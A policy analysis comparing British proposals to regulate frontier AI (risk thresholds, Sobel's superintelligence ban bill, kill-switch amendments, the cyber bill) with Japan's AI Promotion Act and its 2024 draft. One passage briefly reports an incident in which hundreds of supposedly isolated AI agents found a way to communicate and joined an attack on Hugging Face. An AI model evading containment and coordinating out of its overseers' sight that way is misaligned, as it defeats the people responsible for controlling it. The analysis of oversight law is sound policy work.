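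| Proposal | What it would cover | Who would decide | How far it defines the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights committee, 14 September | "Higher risk" systems and models | A new law and a single regulator | Risk levels left undefined |
| Sobel's bill, 8 September | Systems able to overpower the British state, and their "precursors" | Home Secretary, then the courts | Defined in words, with no figures |
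| "Kill switch" amendments, May and September | AI systems posing a catastrophic risk | Secretary of State | Defined in words |
| Government clause, 19 October | Developers that essential services depend on, on one reading | Regulators and ministers | Details left to secondary legislation |
| Business committee, 18 November | "Designated high-risk systems" | Ministers set acceptable risk and a regulator enforces it | No criterion reported |
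| Burnham's guardrails, 30 November | AI developers in general | Nobody, unless countries agree rules | None |

### Levels of risk

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, found that British law applies to AI mainly at the point of deployment, which puts most of the responsibility on users rather than designers. The committee called for an AI bill that would classify systems and models by risk and impose heavier duties on the riskier ones, according to the announcement of its report, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. A single regulator would set codes of practice and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Companies throughout the supply chain would have to carry out due diligence in proportion to their role and the seriousness of the risk. The committee also proposed banning some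 uses, such as subliminal techniques, after a public consultation on the details.

Neither account explains how to tell a higher-risk model from a lower-risk one, and it would be hard to cover all the committee's concerns with a single test. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* lists risks ranging from biased decisions about individuals to AI systems that override their instructions. A recruitment tool built on a small model can be risky because of how an employer uses it, while a frontier model may be dangerous before it has any customers. The EU's AI Act deals with this by classifying high-risk uses separately from general-purpose models with systemic risk, and it counts FLOP only for the models.

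### The business committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, successor to the committee that questioned Narayan in July, concentrated more on the developers of advanced AI. Its report of 18 November, *Guardrails for Growth*, called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The current session opened in May 2026 and sessions usually last about a year, so the bill would probably not appear before spring 2027. SCL lists the ten weaknesses that the committee wants ministers to address:

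1. Britain has not defined unacceptable harms or set risk thresholds.
2. No statute gives the authorities access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, testing, internal use and containment are insufficient.
5. Developers of high-risk systems do not have to produce a safety assessment, open to independent scrutiny, before deployment.
6. Companies have no duty to report incidents and near misses.
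7. The authorities cannot restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for models whose release nobody can reverse.
9. Liability rules and routes to redress are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The first gap is the lack of a legal trigger, and most of the other gaps cannot be closed without one. Parliament cannot require safety assessments for high-risk systems, for example, until someone decides which systems are high-risk. Companies currently decide this themselves. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they apply different safety thresholds and assess their own systems against them. Former employees described commercial pressures and contract terms that can discourage staff from raising concerns.

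The committee wanted ministers to decide which risks society should accept, because ministers answer to Parliament. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate statutory regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could require developers to have their safety claims checked externally, and could pause high-risk training runs or tests. It could also delay or ban a release, and shut down a service whose risks nobody could control.

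Keeping enforcement separate from AISI partly addresses the Tony Blair Institute's concern that companies would trust AISI less if it became a regulator. But developers might still be guarded if they expected AISI to pass everything it learned to the regulator. Parliament would have to decide which findings AISI must share, and whether it could keep a weakness confidential while a developer fixed it.

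The committee would require developers of "designated high-risk systems" to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. SCL's summary does not specify who would designate a system or by what criterion, such as compute, a level of ability, the developer's revenue or the number of users. The full report may be more specific. The committee probably expects ministers to set the criterion, since its first complaint is that Britain lacks risk thresholds and it gives ministers the job of deciding what risks are acceptable. The division of roles suggests that the regulator would then apply the criterion.

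The committee was more definite about what should happen after designation, saying that a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use should trigger a new assessment. This would cover cases like the improved version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI retested in May. It would also apply if a company weakened its safeguards without changing the model, which a compute threshold would miss. The developer would usually know about such changes first, so the rule would depend on a duty to report them.

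The power to pause training is harder to design a trigger for, because the regulator could not yet test the model and would have to identify dangerous training runs in some other way. It could rely on the developer's forecasts, apply the rules to a list of named companies, or use planned compute. For instance, the law could require any developer planning a run above 10^26 FLOP to notify the regulator, which could then test an early version and decide whether to designate the model. A compute threshold would therefore be more useful in the law the committee wants, because it insists that safeguards apply during development, than in one that applied only from deployment.

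The regulator's strongest powers would also apply only within Britain, so it could prohibit a company from deploying a model there but could not pause a training run in Texas.

The committee presented safeguards as good for growth. It used OECD productivity estimates to calculate that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It argued that effective protection would give businesses, especially small ones, the confidence to adopt the technology. The £400 billion figure does not show how much of the gain depends on regulation.

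### A ban defined by damage

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, proposed a much stricter law. His Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence in Britain. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

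The bill counts an AI system as superintelligence if it can seriously damage Britain's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. That wording, like the clauses described below, comes from ControlAI's published draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The definition in the bill Sobel introduced, as quoted in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, differs by one word.

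This definition sets a capability threshold but provides no test for it. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a system *could* defeat the state. No existing model clearly meets the definition, and an evaluator could not safely run the experiment that would settle whether one did. The bill's practical force therefore comes from its restrictions on three kinds of "precursor".

The Home Secretary would have to specify compute as a precursor resource. The bill defines compute as the *capacity* to perform operations on hardware designed mainly for AI, not as the total used to train a particular model. The Home Secretary could designate compute suppliers, giving priority to those with a large national share. Designated suppliers would have to record who their customers were, how much compute each received and, where known, what it was for.

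Designated suppliers would also report the share of their capacity used by any customer whose share exceeded a threshold set by the Home Secretary. If the threshold were 5%, a supplier with 100,000 Nvidia H100s would report a customer that used more than 5,000 of them, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about 15 months at half of peak speed. A supplier with 2,000 chips would report a customer that used more than 100, but 100 chips would need over 60 years to reach the same total. The measure would help officials see which customers use a large share of a supplier's capacity, but it would be a poor way to find frontier training runs.

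The bill names four precursor skills: carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring financial resources, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. Each counts only if the system can do it without meaningful human direction. The Home Secretary would prescribe precautions, including filtering training data, against any "material" improvement in these skills. An improvement is material if a qualified evaluator would consider it a meaningful increase. Regulations could add thresholds, but only as evidence of a material improvement, not as a conclusive test.

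**Accelerants** are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The Home Secretary would have to include among them automated AI research and development, in which AI systems design or train other AI systems without a person approving each important stage. Intentionally pursuing it would be a crime in itself.

The precursors would extend the ban well beyond superintelligence. Anyone who deliberately made a material improvement in a precursor skill would commit the main offence. An individual could receive a life sentence, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Intending to produce benefits would be no defence, so a team training a model to find security flaws for defenders could face prosecution.

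The bill would also presume that a developer had run a substantial risk of creating superintelligence if its work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. AISI has measured rapid gains in cyber skills, so the presumption would probably apply to most frontier developers working in Britain. But to convict a developer of recklessness, the prosecution would also have to show that a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have acted differently.

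Sobel's bill would give the authorities inspection powers that AISI lacks. Inspectors with reasonable grounds to suspect an offence could demand access to an AI system and test it without the developer watching. The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop an activity for up to six months if a precursor skill was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security. The order could be renewed, and the company need not have broken any rule. This emergency power is closer to a usable trigger than the definition of superintelligence is, but it still relies on the Home Secretary to judge what level is dangerous.

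The offences would not cover work done wholly abroad. Google DeepMind would be heavily exposed to them because many of its Gemini teams work in London, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could continue their American research.

The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November. None of the accounts cited here records a debate or a vote that day, and private members' bills often get neither. The government had already refused to support the bill, telling Figueiredo that a ban was not the "right approach". MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose such bills to draw attention to an issue.

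### Powers in the cyber bill

Peers also tried to regulate AI through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates security rules for essential services such as energy and health. Unlike the other proposals, it is a government bill and has a good chance of becoming law. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, its numerical trigger would cover data centres with an IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own needs.

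These figures can be compared roughly with a compute threshold. If each H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, a 1-megawatt site could hold about 700 chips and would take nine years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A 10-megawatt site would take about eleven months. But the bill uses megawatts to identify data centres whose failure would disrupt the country, and the duties it imposes concern the security of the site, so they would be the same whether the site trained a frontier model or stored photographs. The bill does show that ministers will accept a number as a legal trigger when it measures something reasonably stable.

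Sobel had proposed a "kill switch" amendment in the Commons in May. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, it would have let a minister shut down an AI system or data centre that posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises, and could have challenged an order in the High Court. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports that the amendment also defined superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and "upend international stability".

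*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that peers were calling for similar powers by early September. Lord Clement-Jones proposed the Lords amendment, and the government resisted it, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". This is largely true of models running on American servers or copied onto thousands of private machines. The argument is weaker for a dangerous system running in a British data centre, a case Sobel's amendment was partly meant to cover.

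Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on AISI's powers, continuing his campaign to give it a statutory basis. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* links them to the July attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents took part after finding a way to communicate. Such an attack can begin inside a developer's own tests, before any British organisation has used the model, so regulation at the point of use would come too late. Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend new sectors for regulation as threats emerged. The government was rejecting a single regulator when Mondaq's article appeared.

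The government then tabled its own clause on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, with secondary legislation and an industry consultation to follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical comment piece, argues that the clause goes much further and would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and penalise those that refuse.

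Smith explained that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could come within the bill as a "critical supplier". Under the bill as first introduced, regulators would decide which suppliers were critical. The trigger would then be whether essential services depend on a model, regardless of its compute or abilities. This fits ministers' preference for regulating AI where people use it, since the duty would apply first to a hospital or power company and then extend to the developer.

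Dependence is a reasonable test for protecting infrastructure but a poor one for finding dangerous models. It could cover an ordinary model that helps balance the electricity grid, yet it would not have covered Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, because no British organisation had it. A developer could also avoid the duty by refusing to supply essential services, which might leave British hospitals with worse tools.

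Smith also warned that regulation was already delaying access to new models. She cited GovAI research finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain, and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so such a law cannot have caused the British delays. But they suggest that some developers treat Britain as an optional market, which would weaken any threat to exclude them from it.

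It is unclear how much of the clause will survive. On 30 November, 10 Downing Street promised to pass the bill. Its summary mentioned data centres, managed IT providers and 24-hour reporting of serious attacks, but not a power to inspect AI developers.

### Burnham's guardrails

The government's other announcements since September have been less specific. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, promised to "explore" strengthening the cyber bill against AI-related risks, including loss of control, and to look at how companies could report near misses. The government also began planning for serious incidents involving AI agents, which could develop faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. He set no penalty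 for ignoring this instruction, which is roughly what the companies had already promised in Seoul.

The language became much more urgent on 29 November, when AISI wrote to Andy Burnham the day before he appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of parliamentary committees. In the passages he read out, reported in Nation.Cymru's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, AISI wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was accelerating. It said it was highly uncertain whether AI would eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement. Such development would be close to the automated research that Sobel's bill would make a crime. In these passages, AISI assessed the danger but did not recommend a legal threshold.

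Burnham responded with four "guardrails", which he wants other countries to adopt:

- Humans can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes to turn them into a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit, which Britain will host on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. AISI is to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

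The guardrails on openness and independent checks resemble the business committee's demands for incident reporting and outside verification. But the committee wanted Parliament to impose these requirements on developers of designated systems, whereas Burnham relied on companies to cooperate. He did not specify which developers the guardrails would cover. A compact could eventually include a compute or capability threshold, but the G20 works by consensus and would need Donald Trump's agreement. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV.

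None of these announcements commits the government to a frontier AI law. Narayan's promise to "legislate wherever necessary" leaves ministers to decide what is necessary, and the only bill Burnham's office named was the cyber bill. At least one of the companies had proposed more than the government was asking for. In a November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for AI legislation that included risk assessments, testing, audits and independent evaluators.

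The business committee had anticipated an international plan of this kind. It gave ministers three months to publish their objectives for the G20 presidency, with milestones and named ministers, but warned that pursuing an agreement must not delay safeguards at home. By convention, the government replies to select committee reports within two months, so its answer on an AI Safety and Security Bill is due in January 2027.

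## What does Japan's AI Promotion Act say about models?

Japan's AI Promotion Act has no rules specific to AI models. It covers AI technology in general, requires businesses to cooperate with government policy, and sets no penalties. A year before the government introduced it, a working group attached to the ruling party had outlined a different law, under which the state would designate developers of large models and punish those that broke the rules.

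### The draft of February 2024

The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) set up a project team on AI in January 2023 under the lawmaker Masaki Taira. Four lawyers and a professor who volunteered with the team later wrote an outline of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI". *Draft on Legal Governance for Promoting Responsible AI* (Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Europe, the United States and China were moving towards binding rules for frontier models, while Japan relied mainly on guidelines.

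They described two ways in which this could hurt Japan. In the first, a company offers a frontier model in Japan from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary principles for AI developers. The Japanese government knows nothing about the model's training data or security, so it cannot assess the risk. In the second, a large American company voluntarily shares information with Japan in normal times, but when something goes wrong it deals first with the American and European authorities, which are backed by law. Japan learns about the problem later and in less detail, and the damage may spread in the meantime.

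Britain's trouble getting access to models in 2026 makes the second scenario look realistic. It also suggests that a Japanese law might not have been enough, because both the American government and the developers influenced which foreign testers got access.

The group proposed that the government designate companies as "specified AI foundation model developers" if their foundation models, the general models on which other products are built, had a certain scale and purpose. According to Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft* (2024), the group did not intend to cover start-ups or small models.

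The draft contained no compute figure, although it discussed President Biden's executive order, which used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Tonomura and colleagues left open how to measure scale and purpose, but suggested considering the number of parameters, the training data and whether the model was general-purpose. Training compute is usually calculated from the number of parameters and training tokens, so a regulator that collected both could have estimated it.

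A threshold on parameters alone would have given different results from a compute threshold. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, while training one with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24. A threshold of 100 billion parameters would cover the first model and miss the second, which used more than twice as much compute.

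The group also had to decide how the government would find the companies it wanted to designate. If officials designated companies on their own initiative, they might need powers to investigate them first. If companies had to notify the government, as they do in the EU, the law might need a sanction for those that failed to do so. Another open question was whether to cover only models used in services offered in Japan.

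Designated developers would have had seven duties. They would have had to:

- test AI in especially high-risk areas, both internally and with outsiders
- share information about risks with the government and other companies
- protect unreleased model weights
- have outsiders find and report vulnerabilities
- adopt ways of telling users when they are dealing with generative AI
- publish their systems' abilities and limits
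- promote research on social risks

The group took these from voluntary commitments that 15 companies had made to the American government. It left out an eighth commitment, to develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

The statute would have stated the duties only in general terms, and companies or industry bodies would have written the detailed standards, such as how often and on what scale to attack a model in testing. Lawyers call this co-regulation, and Japan already used a version of it for large online platforms. This approach would have made the rules easier to update but also given the regulated companies considerable influence over them.

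Under the draft, the state would have handled enforcement. Developers would have reported regularly to the government or to a third party such as Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI). The government would have reviewed the reports, published its assessment and, in some cases, asked for corrections. After a breach or an incident, it could have demanded further reports and inspected the company's premises. The draft included financial and criminal penalties but left the amounts undecided.

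### From the draft to the Act

The draft was a proposal by volunteers that the party had not adopted as policy. But at about the same time, Reuters' *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports* said that the LDP would ask the government for an AI law that year and that the project team was preparing rules with penalties for developers such as OpenAI.

The project team's strategy was more cautious. The LDP's Japanese-language *AI White Paper 2024*, dated 11 April, recommended relying on voluntary action, supported by guidelines and "the minimum necessary" binding law. A law covering only a handful of large developers could still have fitted that description. LDP's *AI White Paper 2024* (2024), an English summary, included an extract from a volunteer working group document dated 16 February, probably this draft, so the team had not obviously rejected the idea.

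The government then took over the work. Fukuoka (2025), a lawyer at Nishimura & Asahi, writes that an official study group on AI law started on 2 August 2024 and published a draft interim summary on 26 December. Public comments closed on 23 January 2025, and the group submitted the interim summary on 4 February. The Cabinet approved a bill on 28 February and sent it to the Diet, Japan's parliament, according to Clifford Chance's *Japan's inaugural AI regulations* (2025). The bill omitted designation, the seven duties and the penalties.

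The Diet passed the bill on 28 May (Prime Minister's Office, summary of the Act), and the government promulgated it on 4 June as Act No. 53 of 2025. The first two chapters, which contain the principles, the responsibilities of businesses and the basic policies, took effect that day. The chapters on the national plan and the new headquarters were due to follow within three months (Digital Policy Alert, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development*). They took effect on 1 September, bringing the whole Act into force (One Asia Lawyers Group, 2026).

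### A law about technology

The Act has 28 articles and a few supplementary provisions. The word "model" does not appear in the government's English translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025).

Article 2 defines "artificial intelligence-related technology" as technology needed to substitute artificially for human cognition, inference and judgement, together with technology for information systems that use such technology to process an input and produce an output. This definition covers both spam filters and frontier models.

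The officials who prepared the bill had general-purpose AI mainly in mind, so its definition names human intellectual abilities without tying them to a task. Japan's Cabinet Office (2025) explained this in an article-by-article briefing paper for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills. The paper dates from January 2025, before the Diet had seen the bill, so it is good evidence of the drafters' intentions but does not bind a court. The officials did not create a separate category for general-purpose AI, however, and they expected the definition to also cover chips that speed up training, techniques for cleaning data, and watermarks that identify AI-generated content.

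Under the principles in Article 3, Japan is to keep its own ability to research and develop AI, make its AI industry more competitive, coordinate work from basic research through to everyday use, and take a leading role in international cooperation. Article 3 also requires the state to ensure transparency and take other necessary measures, because AI developed or used for wrong purposes or by inappropriate methods may lead to crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement.

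The briefing paper gives examples of what officials had in mind:

- a developer who trains a system on virus-writing data so that people without expertise can make malware
- a developer who knowingly trains on a pirate website and does nothing to stop the system from producing copies
- a fraudster who clones someone's voice
- an employee who types customers' details into a chatbot without knowing who will receive them

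All of these cases involve someone acting badly or carelessly, so they leave out a developer who follows good practice and finds that its new model is unexpectedly good at cyberattacks, the kind of discovery AISI reported in Britain. Article 3 is probably worded broadly enough to cover that situation, but a law built around misconduct gives officials no reason to pick out the most capable models in advance.

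The Act comes closest to addressing training compute in Article 12, which requires the government to expand large-scale computing facilities and make them available to researchers and businesses. The briefing paper explains that the quality of an AI system is generally proportional to the resources put into it. Compute thresholds rest on much the same assumption, but officials in Japan used it as a reason to supply more computing power.

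### What businesses must do

Article 7 is the main provision for companies. It covers anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services that use AI, or to use AI in their business. This includes both a frontier developer that sells a chatbot in Japan and a shop that uses the chatbot to write advertisements.

Article 7 gives companies two duties. They are to "endeavor" to make their business more efficient and create new industries by actively using AI, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. The first duty is unrelated to safety and is unusual in an AI law because it encourages companies to use more AI. The second could involve safety, but only if the government adopts safety measures.

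The Act deliberately gives businesses a firmer duty to cooperate with the government than it gives research institutes or citizens. Universities and other research institutes need only endeavour to cooperate under Article 6, and the same applies to citizens under Article 8. According to the briefing paper, businesses have the firmer duty because they connect research with the rest of society. A developer that only did research might come under Article 6 and so have the weaker duty, although most large AI companies also sell products.

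Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms. The briefing paper cites the Hiroshima Process, which includes a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems. The officials considered unenforceable guidelines acceptable because the international norms did not require countries to compel anyone. The government issued its guidelines on 19 December 2025. White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* reports that the guidelines recommend matching precautions to risk, involving the people affected, managing risks throughout an AI system's life and responding quickly to new risks. The guidelines are also addressed to overseas businesses.

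Under Article 16, the government is to collect information on AI development and use, analyse cases in which misuse has infringed people's rights, and consider how to respond. It is then to give guidance, advice and information to developers, businesses and others, or take "other necessary measures". The briefing paper suggests that officials had fairly mild steps in mind, such as gathering information through questionnaires and following an investigation with public warnings, policies to promote AI or a review of existing rules. The article does not allow officials to demand a model, enter an office or order a company to stop.

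### The headquarters and the plan

The last two chapters concern how the government organizes its work on AI. Article 19 creates an AI Strategic Headquarters. The prime minister chairs it, and every other minister is a member. The headquarters drafts a national AI plan, which the Cabinet must approve, and coordinates policy among ministries.

Under Article 25, the headquarters may request documents and explanations from ministries, local authorities and certain public corporations. If it finds it "particularly necessary", it may also ask anyone else to cooperate. White & Case interpret this as letting the headquarters ask any entity for cooperation, while the briefing paper described the narrower purpose of consulting outside experts. On either reading, the article sets no penalty for refusing, so the power is much weaker than the European Commission's power to demand information from model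 providers.

Article 18 requires the national plan to set out the government's basic policy, the measures it should take and anything else needed to carry them out. The Cabinet approved the first plan on 23 December 2025 and a second on 14 July 2026. Under the article, ministers can use the plan to decide what the government will do, but not to impose duties on developers.

The following table compares the Act with the draft of the previous year.

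| | Working group's draft, 2024 | AI Promotion Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Designated developers of large foundation models | Anyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business; researchers and citizens have weaker duties |
| Trigger | Designation by scale and purpose, with measures undecided | None |
| Compute threshold | None | None |
| Testing | Internal and external, in especially high-risk areas | No specific duty |
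| Reporting | Regular reports to the government or a third party | No specific duty |
| Investigation | Demands for reports and on-site inspections | Research and analysis, without powers of compulsion |
| Detailed rules | Industry standards and codes of conduct | Non-binding government guidelines |
| Penalties | Financial and criminal, with amounts undecided | None |

The Act also has no risk tiers. Article 7 gives every business the same two duties, whatever it builds, while the EU and South Korea place heavier duties on some AI systems than on others.

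### What if a company ignores the Act?

White & Case describes the Act as a "fundamental law", a type of Japanese statute that sets basic policies and leaves detailed rules to other legislation. The Act imposes legal duties, but they are hard to enforce.

A company meets a duty to endeavour if it tries to make good use of AI, even if it fails, and it would be difficult to show that a company had not tried at all. Such duties are common in Japanese law and sometimes lead to stricter ones. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act of 1985, for instance, originally required employers only to endeavour to treat women equally in recruitment and promotion, but the Diet amended it in 1997 to prohibit discrimination.

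The duty to cooperate is firmer because a company could clearly breach it by refusing, but it requires nothing until the government adopts a measure for companies to cooperate with. White & Case paraphrases Article 7 as a duty to "comply" with government policies, which is stronger than the official translation. Clifford Chance thought the bill's abstract language left it unclear how much authority the government would have over businesses.

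Suppose a company offers Japanese customers a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and refuses to let Japan AISI test it. If the government had made such testing part of its policy, Article 7 would require the company to cooperate, and officials could give it guidance under Article 16. The company could still refuse, because under Japan's Administrative Procedure Act such guidance works only through voluntary cooperation, and officials may not treat a company unfavourably for declining to follow it.

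The government could then make the dispute public. Clifford Chance saw the potential for a "name and shame" approach that could damage the reputation of developers and users who infringe people's rights. The Act does not expressly provide for naming companies, so the power to do so would have to come from Article 16's general wording on information and other measures. Publicity could work well against a company that sells to cautious Japanese businesses, but it would matter much less to a foreign developer with few customers in Japan.

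Japan's Cabinet Office, in its summary of the bill, presented the new law as an addition to the criminal code and industry-specific laws, which would continue to apply. If a model leaked personal data or helped someone commit fraud, the authorities could use those laws. But they mostly apply after someone has done something wrong, so they would not help Japan AISI examine a dangerous model before its release.

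The government's remaining option would be new legislation. Article 10 requires it to take the legislative and financial measures needed to carry out its AI policies. White & Case read this as a basis for more specific AI laws, while the briefing paper treated it as standard wording in many Japanese statutes. Which reading is right matters little in practice, because the Diet would still have to pass any new law in the usual way.

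### The claim about "high-impact" models

The Act does not give the headquarters authority to designate "high-impact" frontier models, although some reports say it does. *From Guidelines to Governance*, an April 2026 compliance article by Tech Jacks Solutions, called this authority "real" and stated that an Expert Investigation Team was defining such models and would probably finish in the third quarter of 2026. It added that thresholds for reporting duties were still to come, and that until the team finished, nobody could tell which developers came under the Act's "most demanding provisions". If this were correct, Japan would already have had a legal basis for singling out frontier models, with only the details undecided.

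Japan's AI Promotion Act does not mention high-impact models, give anyone the power to designate a model or developer, or create a reporting duty that a designation could trigger. Article 7 is no more demanding for large developers than for smaller ones.

The headquarters could not impose binding rules on developers by itself, either. Article 28 allows the Cabinet to settle further matters by order only if they concern the headquarters. Japan's Cabinet Act prohibits Cabinet orders from imposing duties or restricting rights unless a statute authorises it, and the AI Promotion Act does not authorise it for developers. A plan or guidelines could describe some models as high-impact and recommend extra care, but the recommendation would not be binding.

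The source cited for the claim does not support it either. Tech Jacks Solutions attributed the expected date to legal analysts at White & Case. White & Case's alert on the Act describes an Expert Investigation Team, whose members have academic backgrounds in AI and are appointed by the prime minister. But the alert mentions neither a high-impact category nor a 2026 deadline, and it says the Act describes no penalty for businesses that fail to meet their duties.

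Tech Jacks Solutions has been inconsistent about the claim. It stated in one article that the national plan applied to developers of high-impact frontier models, but acknowledged in another that nobody had independently confirmed reports of a future tier for such models. The confusion may have come from foreign laws, since South Korea's AI Basic Act has a category called "high-impact AI" and the EU's test for systemic risk refers to "high-impact capabilities".

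Later descriptions of the Act are also inconsistent with such a power. The OECD's *Act on Promotion of Research, Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-Related Technologies* (2026), an entry added by a national contact point in June, describes the Act as promoting AI and encouraging voluntary action "rather than imposing strict regulation". One Asia Lawyers Group wrote in August that Article 7 was in substance the only provision addressed to companies and that the Act contained no penalties.

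A supplementary provision of the Act requires the government to review the law in light of international trends and social and economic changes, and to act on the results if necessary, but it sets no deadline. According to the briefing paper, the review was meant for risks that had not yet become apparent when the law took effect, and the response could include legislation. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the government promised to review systems across ministries, "including those under the AI Act", and warned that AI agents might find weaknesses in computer systems and carry out attacks on their own. A review could lead to a threshold or a power to designate frontier developers, but the Diet would have to pass a law to create either.

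## Why did Japan rely on voluntary cooperation?

Japan's government explained its reasons most fully in an interim report that the AI Strategy Council (an expert panel) and its study group on AI law adopted on 4 February 2025. The Cabinet approved the AI bill later that month. The study group wanted companies to manage most risks themselves while the government gathered information and gave advice. The government would regulate by law only where it could not expect voluntary efforts to work. By November 2026 some AI providers had reportedly failed to cooperate with official inquiries, and a government panel was proposing penalties.

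### Low use and public unease

The study group was worried that so few people in Japan used AI. In the interim report it cited these figures from the communications ministry's 2024 white paper:

| Country | Individuals using generative AI | Companies using it for work |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9.1% | 46.8% |
| China | 56.3% | 84.4% |
| United States | 46.3% | 84.7% |
| United Kingdom | 39.8% | Not given |
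| Germany | 34.6% | 72.7% |

The group feared that Japan would become less competitive if the gap persisted, and it wanted Japan to be the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI. After the Act passed, the Cabinet Office still listed the country's slow development and use of AI first in its November 2025 summary of why Japan needed the law, followed by public anxiety.

In a draft of the first AI Basic Plan, the national plan that the Act requires, the government also aimed to raise the share of the public using generative AI from about 25% to 50% and eventually 80%, and to attract 1 trillion yen of private investment. These figures come from a press report reposted in thinknablog's *国民の生成AI利用、将来8割* (2025), and the final plan may differ. The 25% estimate was for the fiscal year that ended in March 2025, before the Diet passed the Act, so use was probably rising quickly without the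 Act, although the two surveys may have measured use differently.

The interim report also contained evidence that the public wanted more regulation. In a KPMG survey of about 17,000 people in 17 countries, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, the lowest share in any country. About 77% thought AI needed regulation, which put Japan in the middle of the group. In another survey, of 4,000 people in Japan, 66% wanted the government to strengthen legal measures against crime and other misuse involving AI. A third survey asked 620 people who did not want to use generative AI, or were undecided, what might persuade them to use it. A proper system for monitoring and auditing its use was among the most common answers, at 22%.

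The answers suggest that better oversight could increase the use of AI, but they don't show that the public wanted a law on frontier models. A person worried about voice-cloning fraud, for example, may want longer sentences for fraudsters and have no opinion about testing models. The study group agreed that people would use AI more if it were safe and transparent, but it expected to achieve most of that through guidelines.

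### The case for guidelines

The study group compared laws with guidelines and acknowledged that penalties make rules more effective because the authorities can compel companies to obey. But lawmakers need time to define exactly what they are prohibiting, and the resulting law may hold back the industry. Officials can revise guidelines quickly and with less effect on innovation, but they depend on companies' goodwill. The group also thought that a law without penalties could influence companies simply by stating their duties. The AI Promotion Act took this form.

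The claim about speed has held up fairly well. Two ministries published their AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024 and updated them that November. They issued version 1.2 on 31 March 2026, according to One Asia Lawyers Group. A legislature could hardly have kept pace, but ministers could have under delegated powers like those the Tony Blair Institute recommended for Britain.

The study group also argued that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that new rules might make them more cautious about research and products than the rules required. This is plausible for a bank deciding whether to adopt a chatbot, but it is a poor argument against duties on frontier developers, because the group itself observed that foreign companies provided much of the generative AI used in Japan. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would also almost certainly have exempted every Japanese developer at the time.

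Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, attributes Japan's emphasis on innovation and "soft law" (non-binding rules) to its culture and social background. This may explain a general preference, but Japanese culture evidently did not rule out binding regulation. Lawyers working with the ruling party proposed criminal penalties for frontier developers in 2024, and the government returned to penalties in 2026.

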